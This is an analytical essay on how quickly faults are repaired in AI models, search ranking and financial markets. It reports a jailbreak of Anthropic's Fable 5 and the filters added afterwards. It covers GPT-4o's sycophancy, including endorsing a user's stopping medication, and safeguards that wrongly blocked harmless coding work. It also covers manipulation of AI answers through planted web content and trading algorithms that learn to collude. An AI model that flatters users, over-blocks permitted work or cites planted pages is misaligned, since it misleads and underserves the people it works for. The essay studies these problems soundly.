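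Part of the difficulty was that they had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5 and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report, though she had read it because Anthropic chose to share it with her. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

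Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily other people can learn the method. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme. An agreed scale could settle some of the argument in advance, though governments would still have to accept the scores. Officials have also started to intervene earlier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

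The government may not be able to keep using this route. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground," because Congress never designed those powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

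### How well quick safeguard repairs hold up

Anthropic says its new filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If people tried it 10,000 times a day, fewer than 100 attempts would succeed, and Anthropic says the results would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure covers only that method. Whether safeguards keep up with the people trying to defeat them depends more on how soon someone finds another, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding them. It considers a fully robust model "probably impossible." By 30 June, three weeks after launch, nobody had reported a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities, which is encouraging, although the model had been offline for most of that time.

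Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. No independent figures accompany that judgement, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting it.

The new filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had got worse. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests. Part of the improvement came from a looser rule, since the company now lets the model look for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them.

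Disclosing a safeguard can make it less accurate. In June Anthropic gave Fable 5 a hidden safeguard that affected some machine-learning work, then made it visible after users objected. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company acknowledged that people can get around a visible safeguard more easily, so the filter has to be broader and will block more legitimate work.

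### Copies that an update cannot reach

Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main Kimi models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run them privately. The company can release a safer version later, but that would not change the copies people already have, and a letter like Lutnick's could not shut those copies down.

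If Anthropic's tests are right, people with access to Kimi K2.7 had the ability described in the Amazon report throughout the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. Withdrawing a hosted model does more good when no downloadable model can do the same thing, but the benefit is temporary. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability six months after hosted ones, central control over that ability lasts about six months. Private copies have one protection, which is that a provider can't send them a bad update, so the April 2025 GPT-4o update didn't affect people running open models at home.

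Even copies of a hosted model rarely all run the same version. Companies that build products on a model often stay on a dated version, because a sudden change could break their software. A provider can force them to move, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that running sessions then ended in errors and developers' requests stopped working. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also came back later than access through Anthropic's own products. A provider that wants to avoid such disruption will leave the older version running, along with any fault in it. A provider also has to know which versions are running, and OpenAI overlooked one relative of its July 2026 model for several days.

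### Faults that bring no complaint

OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o fault within days, partly because it was obvious. Users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. One person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

Milder sycophancy might have lasted for months. People who receive agreeable answers have little reason to complain, and they may press the thumbs-up button. Rare faults are also hard to notice. Suppose a model holds 100 million conversations a day, gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000, and one affected user in 1,000 reports it. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers a day and a single report, which staff would have to find among all the other complaints. A provider could repair this fault within hours, but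 someone would have to look for it first. Tests written for a particular fault help, but OpenAI added its sycophancy tests only after users had shown that it needed them.

### Repairs that make something else worse

OpenAI was still adjusting how much ChatGPT flatters users 18 months later. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, to give shorter and less ingratiating answers. According to Infobae's description of OpenAI's report, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, but fewer than the August model.

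Answers in OpenAI's health test became about 12% shorter, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 overall and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. The score on a mental-health test dropped by about three points, which is probably too much to be chance. OpenAI published no comparable figures for flattery, so outsiders can't weigh any gain in honesty against the extra errors. The results also don't show whether the change in tone caused those errors or merely came in the same update.

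OpenAI's existing tests showed this side effect, and the company released the update anyway. In April 2025 it had no test for the side effect that mattered. A provider that can update a model every few weeks can introduce new faults at the same pace, and it will mainly notice the ones it knows how to measure.

### Users who want the old version back

Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, some found the new model cold and asked for GPT-4o back, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). The two groups may have been different people, and the version that users missed in August was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. But a provider guided by the volume of complaints would have to adjust its models in opposite directions within four months.

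The same thing happened in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Hundreds of posts asked the company to keep it. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some users objected to the quality of the newer models, saying that they cut too much when summarising and are less reliable than GPT-5.6 for security work. OpenAI is giving paying subscribers a few more weeks with the old model. That is reasonable for a change of style, but if the old model had a dangerous fault, those weeks would be part of the exposure window.

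## Google Search against mass-produced spam

Google runs its search engine on its own servers, so it can change the ranking for every searcher at once, much as OpenAI could replace GPT-4o. But the people exploiting the ranking work outside the company and start adapting to a fix as soon as it takes effect.

A search engine can't observe whether a page will help the searcher, so it ranks pages by signals, which are measurable features that tend to go with usefulness. A page that contains the query's words is more likely to be relevant, and a page that many sites link to is more likely to be good. PageRank, Google's original formula for links, gives more weight to links from sites that are themselves widely linked. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the score as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a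 site.

In a simplified version of PageRank, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. If two pages each have five links, one with a score of 10 passes on 2 points per link, while one with a score of 0.05 passes on 0.01. One link from the popular page therefore adds as much to a score as 200 links from obscure pages. A publisher can earn the popular link by writing something worth citing, buy it, or set up 200 obscure pages instead. All three raise the score equally, but only good writing helps readers. Ranking by keywords has the same weakness, because a publisher can repeat popular search terms, even in white text on a white background. Google bans buying links to raise rankings, setting up pages just to link to a site, and stuffing pages with keywords.

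Publishers of product reviews have a strong reason to try spam tactics. Many review sites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. A high ranking brings readers who already trust the search engine, so spending money on ranking can be more profitable than spending it on testing products.

### Rounds of updates, 2011 to 2026

Panda, released to US searchers on 23 February 2011, targeted thin and copied articles. Content farms such as eHow wrote pages to match popular searches, and Google had been fighting them for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011). *Google “Farmer” Update* (2011), by the marketing agency Search Influence, traces the concern to 2009, when Google began finding far more new pages. If so, the practice had worked for about two years before Panda.

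Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. The change reached English-language searchers worldwide in April, along with a new signal based on the sites that users had blocked. It reached most other languages on 12 August, more than five months after the first launch, which gave content farms in those languages extra time.

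Penguin followed on 24 April 2012. It mainly hit sites with too many low-quality links pointing to them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). Google's guidelines already forbade the practices it targeted, so publishers had used them without penalty for an unknown time. Google had warned of a change about five weeks earlier. According to SISTRIX's *Google Penguin Update*, Google expected on 24 April to launch the update within days, and the update affected about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones. Google released further rounds in May and October 2012, and a fourth in May 2013 that noticeably affected 2.3% of US English queries.

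These percentages measure how often the results changed. Measuring how often the new results were better would require someone to judge the pages.

In March 2024 Google announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", the creation of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older policy covered automatically generated content, but Google could no longer always tell whether software had written a bad page. Google therefore based the new policy on the publisher's purpose, whether people or software wrote the pages (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). ChatGPT had been public for about 15 months by then, and human content farms had used similar methods for much longer.

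The accompanying spam update took 15 days to roll out. A core update, which changes the main ranking systems, took 45 days, though Google had expected at most a month. The company predicted a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. As quoted in iThinkDifferent's *Google’s March 2024 update targets spam and promotes quality content* (2024), that forecast came from Google's own evaluations and included the effect of its earlier efforts, so it can't show how much the March changes achieved.

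Google released one more spam update in 2025 and four in 2026. Most of the dates below come from Google's status dashboard.

| Spam update began | Roll-out | Days since the previous spam update began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 26 days 15 hours | 250 |
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours 30 minutes | 210 |
| 24 June 2026 | 2 days 1 hour | 92 |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days 16 hours | 55 |
| 24 September 2026 | Nearly 14 days | 37 |

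The interval has shrunk a lot, and Google's automated filters also work between updates. But outsiders can't tell how long a given trick survived, because Google didn't announce new targets for these updates. Google also refused to say what share of queries the September update affected, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

Some mass-produced pages were still ranking more than two and a half years after the 2024 policy. During the core update of 10 to 24 November 2026, the consultant Lily Ray charted six sites whose folders held thousands of pages made from one template, such as a page for every telephone area code. The folders fell quickly in the rankings, while the sites' main product pages held steady. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) quotes her as saying the same problems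 had hurt sites "for years." Ray didn't name the sites, and six examples can't show how many similar folders Google had already caught.

### Measurements from outside Google

The most careful study of repeated updates covers the period just before the 2024 policy. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They got Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on, and also used Bing and DuckDuckGo. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

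Commission-paying links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage and 42% of those from Bing, compared with 18% from a simple research search engine. The rate in a large sample of the web was 2.35%, but comparing against that exaggerates the problem because most web pages aren't reviews and have no reason to carry such links. Higher-ranked pages also tended to have more of these links and more repetitive text.

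The Google results with the most affiliate links had far fewer of them after September 2022, and the number fell sharply again after updates in February and April 2023. Several spam sites vanished entirely. Between updates, pages with affiliate links slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a continuing struggle with spam in which Google's gains were mostly short-lived, though its results improved somewhat over the year. Text became more repetitive on all three search engines studied.

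The timing suggests that the updates caused the falls, but there was no version of Google without the updates for comparison. Commission links are also an imperfect sign of spam, since honest reviewers use them too. The results may not apply to other kinds of search, because product reviews are unusually profitable to manipulate.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the AI-detection software's errors. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked, and the difference remained when they compared pages of similar language, length and type of web address. So links still carry some information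 about a page. But many honest writers use AI for editing, so 24% is not an estimate of spam.

A stricter test counts only sites that consist mostly of machine-written prose. He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) report in *DeGenTWeb* that such sites made up 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026. In 10,000 how-to searches they ran on Bing in 2025, 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written, and about two thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. Both percentages are probably too low, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

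An earlier version of the work, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), found that 9.84% of sites in Bing's results were mostly machine-written, against 4.30% of a random sample. However, the random sample included sites archived before ChatGPT existed, and among those first archived in 2024 or 2025 the share was 10.08%. This suggests that Bing was neither favouring machine-written sites nor keeping many out. Machine-written sites also did not rank significantly lower than others. Google may do better, since Bing was more vulnerable to review spam in the 2022–23 study, but this work did not test Google.

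### Cheaper pages and more variants

He and colleagues generated text for about 1,500 test sites of 15 pages each on a budget of $300, or about 1.3 cents a page. At that price, Google has to act much faster to make spam unprofitable. Suppose a spam page earns 10 cents a day while it ranks. A page written by a freelancer for $20 would need 200 days to repay its cost, so a Google update every 37 days could make it a bad investment. A generated page would repay its cost in about three hours.

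Most generated pages never rank, however. If Google's filters let one in 100 through, each page that gets through costs $1.30 and earns that back in 13 days. If they let one in 1,000 through, each costs $13 and takes 130 days to earn it back, so updates every 37 days would make the business unprofitable again. Continuous filters therefore complement periodic updates, because the filters raise the cost of each page that gets through and the updates shorten the time it has to earn the money back.

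Cheap pages also make Google's ranking signals harder to keep secret. When Google launched Penguin, it said it couldn't reveal its signals because people would use them to game the results. But publishers can still see where their pages rank and use that to infer the signals. Suppose longer titles raise a page by one place on average, and other differences typically move pages by about five places. Detecting the effect reliably takes roughly 400 pages with long titles and 400 with short ones. The experiment costs $16,000 at $20 a page, or about $10 at 1.3 cents a page.

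Google forbids automated queries for checking rankings, which makes such experiments harder. During the November 2026 update, third-party tracking tools gave erratic readings for several days. But Google runs Search Console, a free service that shows owners how their pages perform, and honest publishers need it. Secrecy probably still helps, because Google can change its signals after a publisher has worked them out, but it delays publishers less than it did when a person had to write every test page.

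### Getting quoted in AI-written answers

By November 2026 Google was showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on more than 80% of searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of people who saw a summary clicked one of its sources, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. Companies therefore have more reason to get their names into the summaries themselves.

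Publishers now buy advice on doing this, under the name generative engine optimisation. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes a BBC investigation which found that misleading web content could change the answers of Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots. In June 2026, 404 Media reported that companies were using Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search (cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026). These reports show that manipulation is possible and that companies are trying it, but not how often it changes what people read.

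In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. According to a detector, about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited were AI-generated. Some of those pages may be accurate, so the figure measures how easily AI-written pages get into answers rather than how much manipulation occurs.

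Changing a page's format seems to have little effect on how often AI cites it. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the pages' properties explained 2.8%. Summary boxes and lists of frequently asked questions made no clear difference within a site. But pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions got more citations. This gives publishers a reason to produce a separate page for every question they can think of, which AI makes easy.

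On 15 May 2026 Google changed the wording of its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, which it said only clarified rules it already enforced. The November core update suggests that ordinary ranking repairs can also affect AI answers, since Ray saw AI citations of the templated folders fall along with their rankings. But Google's repairs don't extend to its competitors. ChatGPT rewrites a question into its own searches, and the results rarely match Google's or Bing's, so it can still use a page that Google has demoted until OpenAI deals with it too.

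Some of the spam's influence on AI answers may also last after the page is removed. ChatGPT sometimes names brands without any supporting page, and in controlled experiments, brand names changed how it ranked products described with identical facts. If spam helps make a brand familiar to a model during training, removing the spam from search results won't undo that.

### Honest publishers caught by updates

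Google can penalise a whole site, so a spammer risks losing every page on it. This works well against a publisher with one valuable site, but less well against someone who can generate a new site for 20 cents plus hosting. Many machine-written sites share an owner, according to He and colleagues. A mistaken penalty may remove a site that an honest publisher spent ten years building.

Even a good spam filter is likely to penalise some honest sites. Suppose 5% of sites are spam, and the filter catches all of them but also catches 1% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 sites, it would penalise 500 spam sites and 95 honest ones, so about one in six penalised sites would be honest. Google doesn't publish its real error rate.

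After Panda, publishers complained that sites copying their articles now ranked above the originals, according to Wikipedia's *Google Panda*, and Google publicly asked for examples to help it detect the copiers. Recovery can also be slow, as Google says its systems may take months to determine that a site complies with its policies. That delay makes it harder for spammers to find out which change worked, but it also hinders honest publishers trying to fix a real fault, who may run out of money before their sites recover.

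When a person at Google imposes a manual penalty on a site, the owner gets a notice and can ask for a review. How Google enforces its policy on outside content that borrows an established site's reputation depends on where the searcher is. It applies the manual penalty only to results seen outside the European Economic Area, wherever the publisher is based. For searchers inside the area, it may rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site. An eligible publisher that still disagrees after a review can take the dispute to mediation. These rules protect publishers from some of Google's mistakes, but they also let a section that ranks on its own merits keep drawing visitors in the area after Google has demoted it elsewhere.

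## Trading algorithms and securities regulators

Google's policy on mass-produced pages depends on why a publisher made them, but Google can act on its own guess about the reason. A regulator that accuses a trader of manipulating a market often has to prove what the trader intended, and may have to convince a jury. This can take years, even though the trading takes a fraction of a second.

### How spoofing pays

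Spoofing means misleading other traders about demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Exchanges show the orders waiting to buy and sell, and many trading programs treat a large number of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall.

Suppose buyers are offering $50.00 for a share and sellers are asking $50.02. A spoofer places a real order to buy 1,000 shares at $49.98, then fake orders to sell 20,000 shares at $50.03 and above. Other traders expect a fall and lower their prices, and one of them sells the spoofer 1,000 shares at $49.98. She cancels the fake orders and does the reverse, placing a real order to sell her shares at $50.03 and fake orders to buy 20,000 at lower prices. The price rises, she sells, and she cancels the fake orders again. She makes five cents a share, or $50, perhaps within two seconds. If she does this 500 times in a day, she makes $25,000 before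 fees, at the expense of the people who traded with her at distorted prices.

Her main risk is that somebody accepts a fake order before she cancels it. If that leaves her with 20,000 shares and the price moves five cents against her, she loses $1,000, which is the profit from 20 successful rounds. The scheme makes money only if this happens less than about once in 21 rounds. A program that cancels within milliseconds can stay below that rate much more easily than a person can.

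### From the ban to the first conviction

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was bringing spoofing cases around 2000 under general rules against manipulation. Congress first banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 21 July 2010. The ban took effect in July 2011 and applies to futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

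The Flash Crash happened on 6 May 2010, eleven weeks before the act. US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, temporarily erasing nearly $1 trillion in value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to publish their explanation, which traced the start of the crash to a fund company's automated sale of 75,000 stock-index futures.

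Their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. British police arrested him on US charges on 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May he had used a program to keep up to $200 million of sell orders at prices just too high to be filled. He switched it off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

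Michael Coscia, a New Jersey trader, was the first person a jury convicted of spoofing. He used a program to place fake orders that usually lasted less than a second. He ran it from August to October 2011, starting within weeks of the ban on spoofing taking effect, and made about $1.4 million. US and British regulators fined him in July 2013, prosecutors charged him in October 2014, and the jury found him guilty on 3 November 2015, four years after the trading.

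That ratio exaggerates the problem, because a conviction is meant to deter the next spoofer and doesn't have to keep pace with each trade. But it deters people only if they think they will be caught. In 2013 the CFTC made Coscia hand over his $1.4 million gain and pay another $1.4 million. A trader who expected that penalty and nothing worse would still profit on average if the chance of being caught were below one half. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent, but it may not stop spoofing immediately. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase paid $920 million to settle cases that included spoofing by its traders as late as 2016.

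### The audit trail

Before 2010, US regulators had to piece together what happened in the stock market from separate records. Their main tool for requesting data from brokers, the electronic blue sheets, dates from the late 1980s and replaced questionnaires on blue paper. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the blue sheets cover only completed trades, not orders, changes or cancellations. They would include the spoofer's 1,000-share trades, which would look ordinary, but not her fake orders.

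Some exchanges and associations also kept records of orders, but in different formats and with different gaps. Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, recalled that regulators had no readily available consolidated order data during the Flash Crash. The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order for US shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation.

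| Date | Step | Time since the Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposed the rule | 20 days |
| 18 July 2012 | SEC adopted it | 2 years 2 months |
| 15 November 2016 | SEC approved the exchanges' joint plan | 6 years 6 months |
| 20 April 2020 | SEC allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases | Nearly 10 years |
| 1 September 2021 | The brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, retired its older order records | 11 years 4 months |
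| 15 July 2024 | Exchanges told the SEC that the system was fully in place | 14 years 2 months |

Regulators could use much of the database before 2024, since FINRA would not have retired its older system otherwise, so eleven years is a fairer estimate of the delay than fourteen. That is still a long time, given that the SEC had proposed the system within three weeks. The rule required competing exchanges to design, run and pay for it together.

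The market also grew while the system was being built. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

The delay explains why regulators were slow to notice spoofing in shares, but it doesn't explain the Sarao and Coscia cases. Both men traded futures, which the audit trail leaves out, and the futures exchanges already recorded every order on their own markets. The Chicago exchange had questioned Sarao about his orders before the crash. Somebody still had to recognise his pattern among millions of other cancelled orders and convince investigators that it mattered.

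Since 2025 the SEC has been cutting the system back. It no longer requires the database to hold customers' names, addresses and years of birth. An investigator can still follow one customer's orders across brokers through an anonymous code, but has to ask the brokers separately who the customer is. In March 2026 the SEC also allowed the exchanges to delete all data older than three years (Newsfile, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs*, 2026). Prosecutors charged Sarao nearly five years after the Flash Crash. Under a three-year limit, that day's records would have been gone from the database by then, unless investigators had copied them in time.

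On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). In August, the change looked unlikely before late 2027 (Accounting Today, *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*).

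A single owner could fix faults in the system without waiting for 29 others to agree. Single ownership would also end a long dispute over who pays for the system, in which an appeals court threw out one funding arrangement in 2025. But the database would then depend on Congress for funding, and CNA points out that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's current chairman contributed, called for abolishing the database.

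### Controls that act within seconds

Exchanges can stop some kinds of disruption without finding out who caused it. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in stock-index futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. By 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC had approved similar pauses for individual large stocks. The rule depended only on prices and time, so the SEC could approve it without agreement on what had caused the crash.

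US markets now have three main kinds of automatic control:

- A circuit breaker halts the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.
- A price band stops trades in one share too far from its recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.
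- A pre-trade risk check blocks an order before it reaches the exchange, for example because it is far too large or would exceed the customer's credit. The SEC has required brokers to run such checks since 2011.

These controls work well against sudden collapses and typing errors, but they can fail. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The requirement for pre-trade checks had been in force for about a year, but Knight's checks were inadequate. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares.

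None of them would stop the spoofer in the example. She moved a $50 share by a few cents, and the price band would allow $2.50 in either direction. Her 20,000-share orders could pass a risk check because a pension fund might place the same orders with the intention of trading.

An exchange could ban cancelling an order within a second, but honest traders also cancel quickly when prices change, and a ban would make them offer worse prices. Less than 1% of Coscia's large orders on one exchange stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. But about a third of the others' large orders were also filled or cancelled within a second, so speed alone doesn't identify a spoofer.

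The jury also heard from the programmer who wrote Coscia's software to his instructions. Such evidence distinguishes a trader who changed his mind from one who never meant to trade, and an exchange's computer can't obtain it in the milliseconds before a trade.

### India's order against Jane Street

A trader can also influence a price with real orders. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of influencing Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, in this way and barred the firm from the country's markets.

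Many traders bet on the index through options, whose value depends on the index's level when they expire. SEBI alleges that on expiry days Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures to hold the index up. While the index was high, the firm allegedly built much larger positions in options that would gain when it fell, then sold the shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that the firm traded heavily near the end of an expiry day to push the final index level in its favour, a tactic SEBI calls "extended marking the close".

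*SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives SEBI's figures for January 2023 to March 2025. Jane Street gained ₹44,358 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and other futures (a crore is ten million rupees). Its net profit was ₹36,671 crore, the $4.3 billion reported in *Jane Street curbed in India after $4.3 billion trading gain* (Vishnoi, Hu and Chakraborty, 2025). SEBI called only ₹4,843 crore of this unlawful (about $570 million, or 13%) and based its case on 21 expiry days.

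Losing money on shares while making far more on options fits the alleged scheme, but it is weak evidence by itself. Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. An honest arbitrageur who buys cheap shares and sells overpriced options can also lose on one side and gain on the other. Tiwari, in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, reports the firm's further argument that the bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades. If the trades were manipulating the index, one would expect the shares to move with them most of the time, so the strength of this argument depends on how often this happened.

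SEBI appears to have noticed the trading partly by accident. In April 2024, Jane Street sued another firm, Millennium, for hiring away traders who ran its secret Indian options strategy. According to Risk.net's *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades*, publicity from the lawsuit drew SEBI's attention. By then the earliest trades in the case were more than a year old.

Two reviews in late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, reportedly found no proof of manipulation and recommended no further action. SEBI still set up a new team that December. Jane Street attributes this to a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates and wants to see the complaint and both reviews. But each review covered only 16 or 17 months of a 27-month period, which the firm acknowledged in a hearing described in Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence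 in market manipulation case*. SEBI therefore had some reason to look again.

In February 2025 the exchange sent Jane Street a caution notice about large positions. The firm says it stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed when nobody would tell it what counted as large. An internal SEBI report had mentioned a limit of around ₹500 crore, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*. A published limit would have been much easier to enforce than a judgement about the purpose of the trades, although traders could have stayed just below it. Regulators in other fields also have to choose between exact rules and judgements about purpose.

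The ban lasted 15 days. SEBI lifted it on 18 July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the ₹4,843 crore. In September the firm asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, to make the regulator hand over more documents. More than a year later, on 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, and SEBI described its case as still at the investigative stage. A SEBI lawyer said the regulator would probably withdraw the order if the firm could show that it had not manipulated the market.

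SEBI could freeze the money before arguing the case, which shortened the exposure window for this one firm but risked punishing a trader who had done nothing wrong. It did not remove the opportunity for others. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies that it accused of using futures trades to distort the prices of less heavily traded shares and profit on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

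### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Spoofing and the trades alleged in India both require someone to intend the deception, but trading algorithms that learn by trial and error may harm a market without anyone intending it.

Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If each holds back and buys 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But if one buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000, the first makes $20,250 and the second makes $13,500. Each is therefore tempted to buy more, and they will keep holding back only if something discourages buying more. One deterrent is the prospect that both will go back to buying 4,000 shares in every later round. Each would then make $2,000 less per round than by holding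 back, so a trader who gained $2,250 by buying more would have lost that gain by the second of those rounds.

People usually need to communicate to keep colluding, and that communication can break competition law. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could learn to collude without communicating. Each simulated trader received information about an asset's true value and chose how much to trade. The market also included traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news about the asset, and a dealer who set the price.

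The traders were Q-learning programs, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Such a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation. It starts by trying actions at random, updates the estimates from its own profits, and gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimates. The programs' inputs were the asset's current value and its previous price and value. They had no information about who else was trading, and nobody told them to cooperate.

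Dou and colleagues compared the results with two theoretical cases, a competitive one in which every trader maximises immediate profit and one in which the traders act as a single monopolist. Across a wide range of conditions, the programs found two different ways to trade less aggressively and earn more than in the competitive case.

When random trading was light and many investors ignored the news, the last price showed fairly clearly whether everyone had held back. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a large one, which in effect punished any program that had not held back. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence."

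When prices were noisier, the programs could no longer tell what the others had done, but they still avoided aggressive trades because of a fault in how they learned. An aggressive trade can lose a lot if random traders happen to push the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program rates the aggressive trade as bad and stops trying it, so it never corrects an estimate that was based on bad luck. Lucky gains don't cause a lasting overestimate, because the program keeps making the trade and its estimate comes back down. This collusion through "artificial stupidity" doesn't require any program to understand or punish the others.

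In both cases prices carry less information about what assets are worth, and other investors lose. But competition law looks for communication or shared intent, and here there is neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so a paper that denies any agreement, communication or intent can't be describing collusion. This is a reasonable point about the word, and probably about current law. It doesn't affect the finding that the programs' behaviour makes prices less informative, and it explains why a regulator might have nobody to charge.

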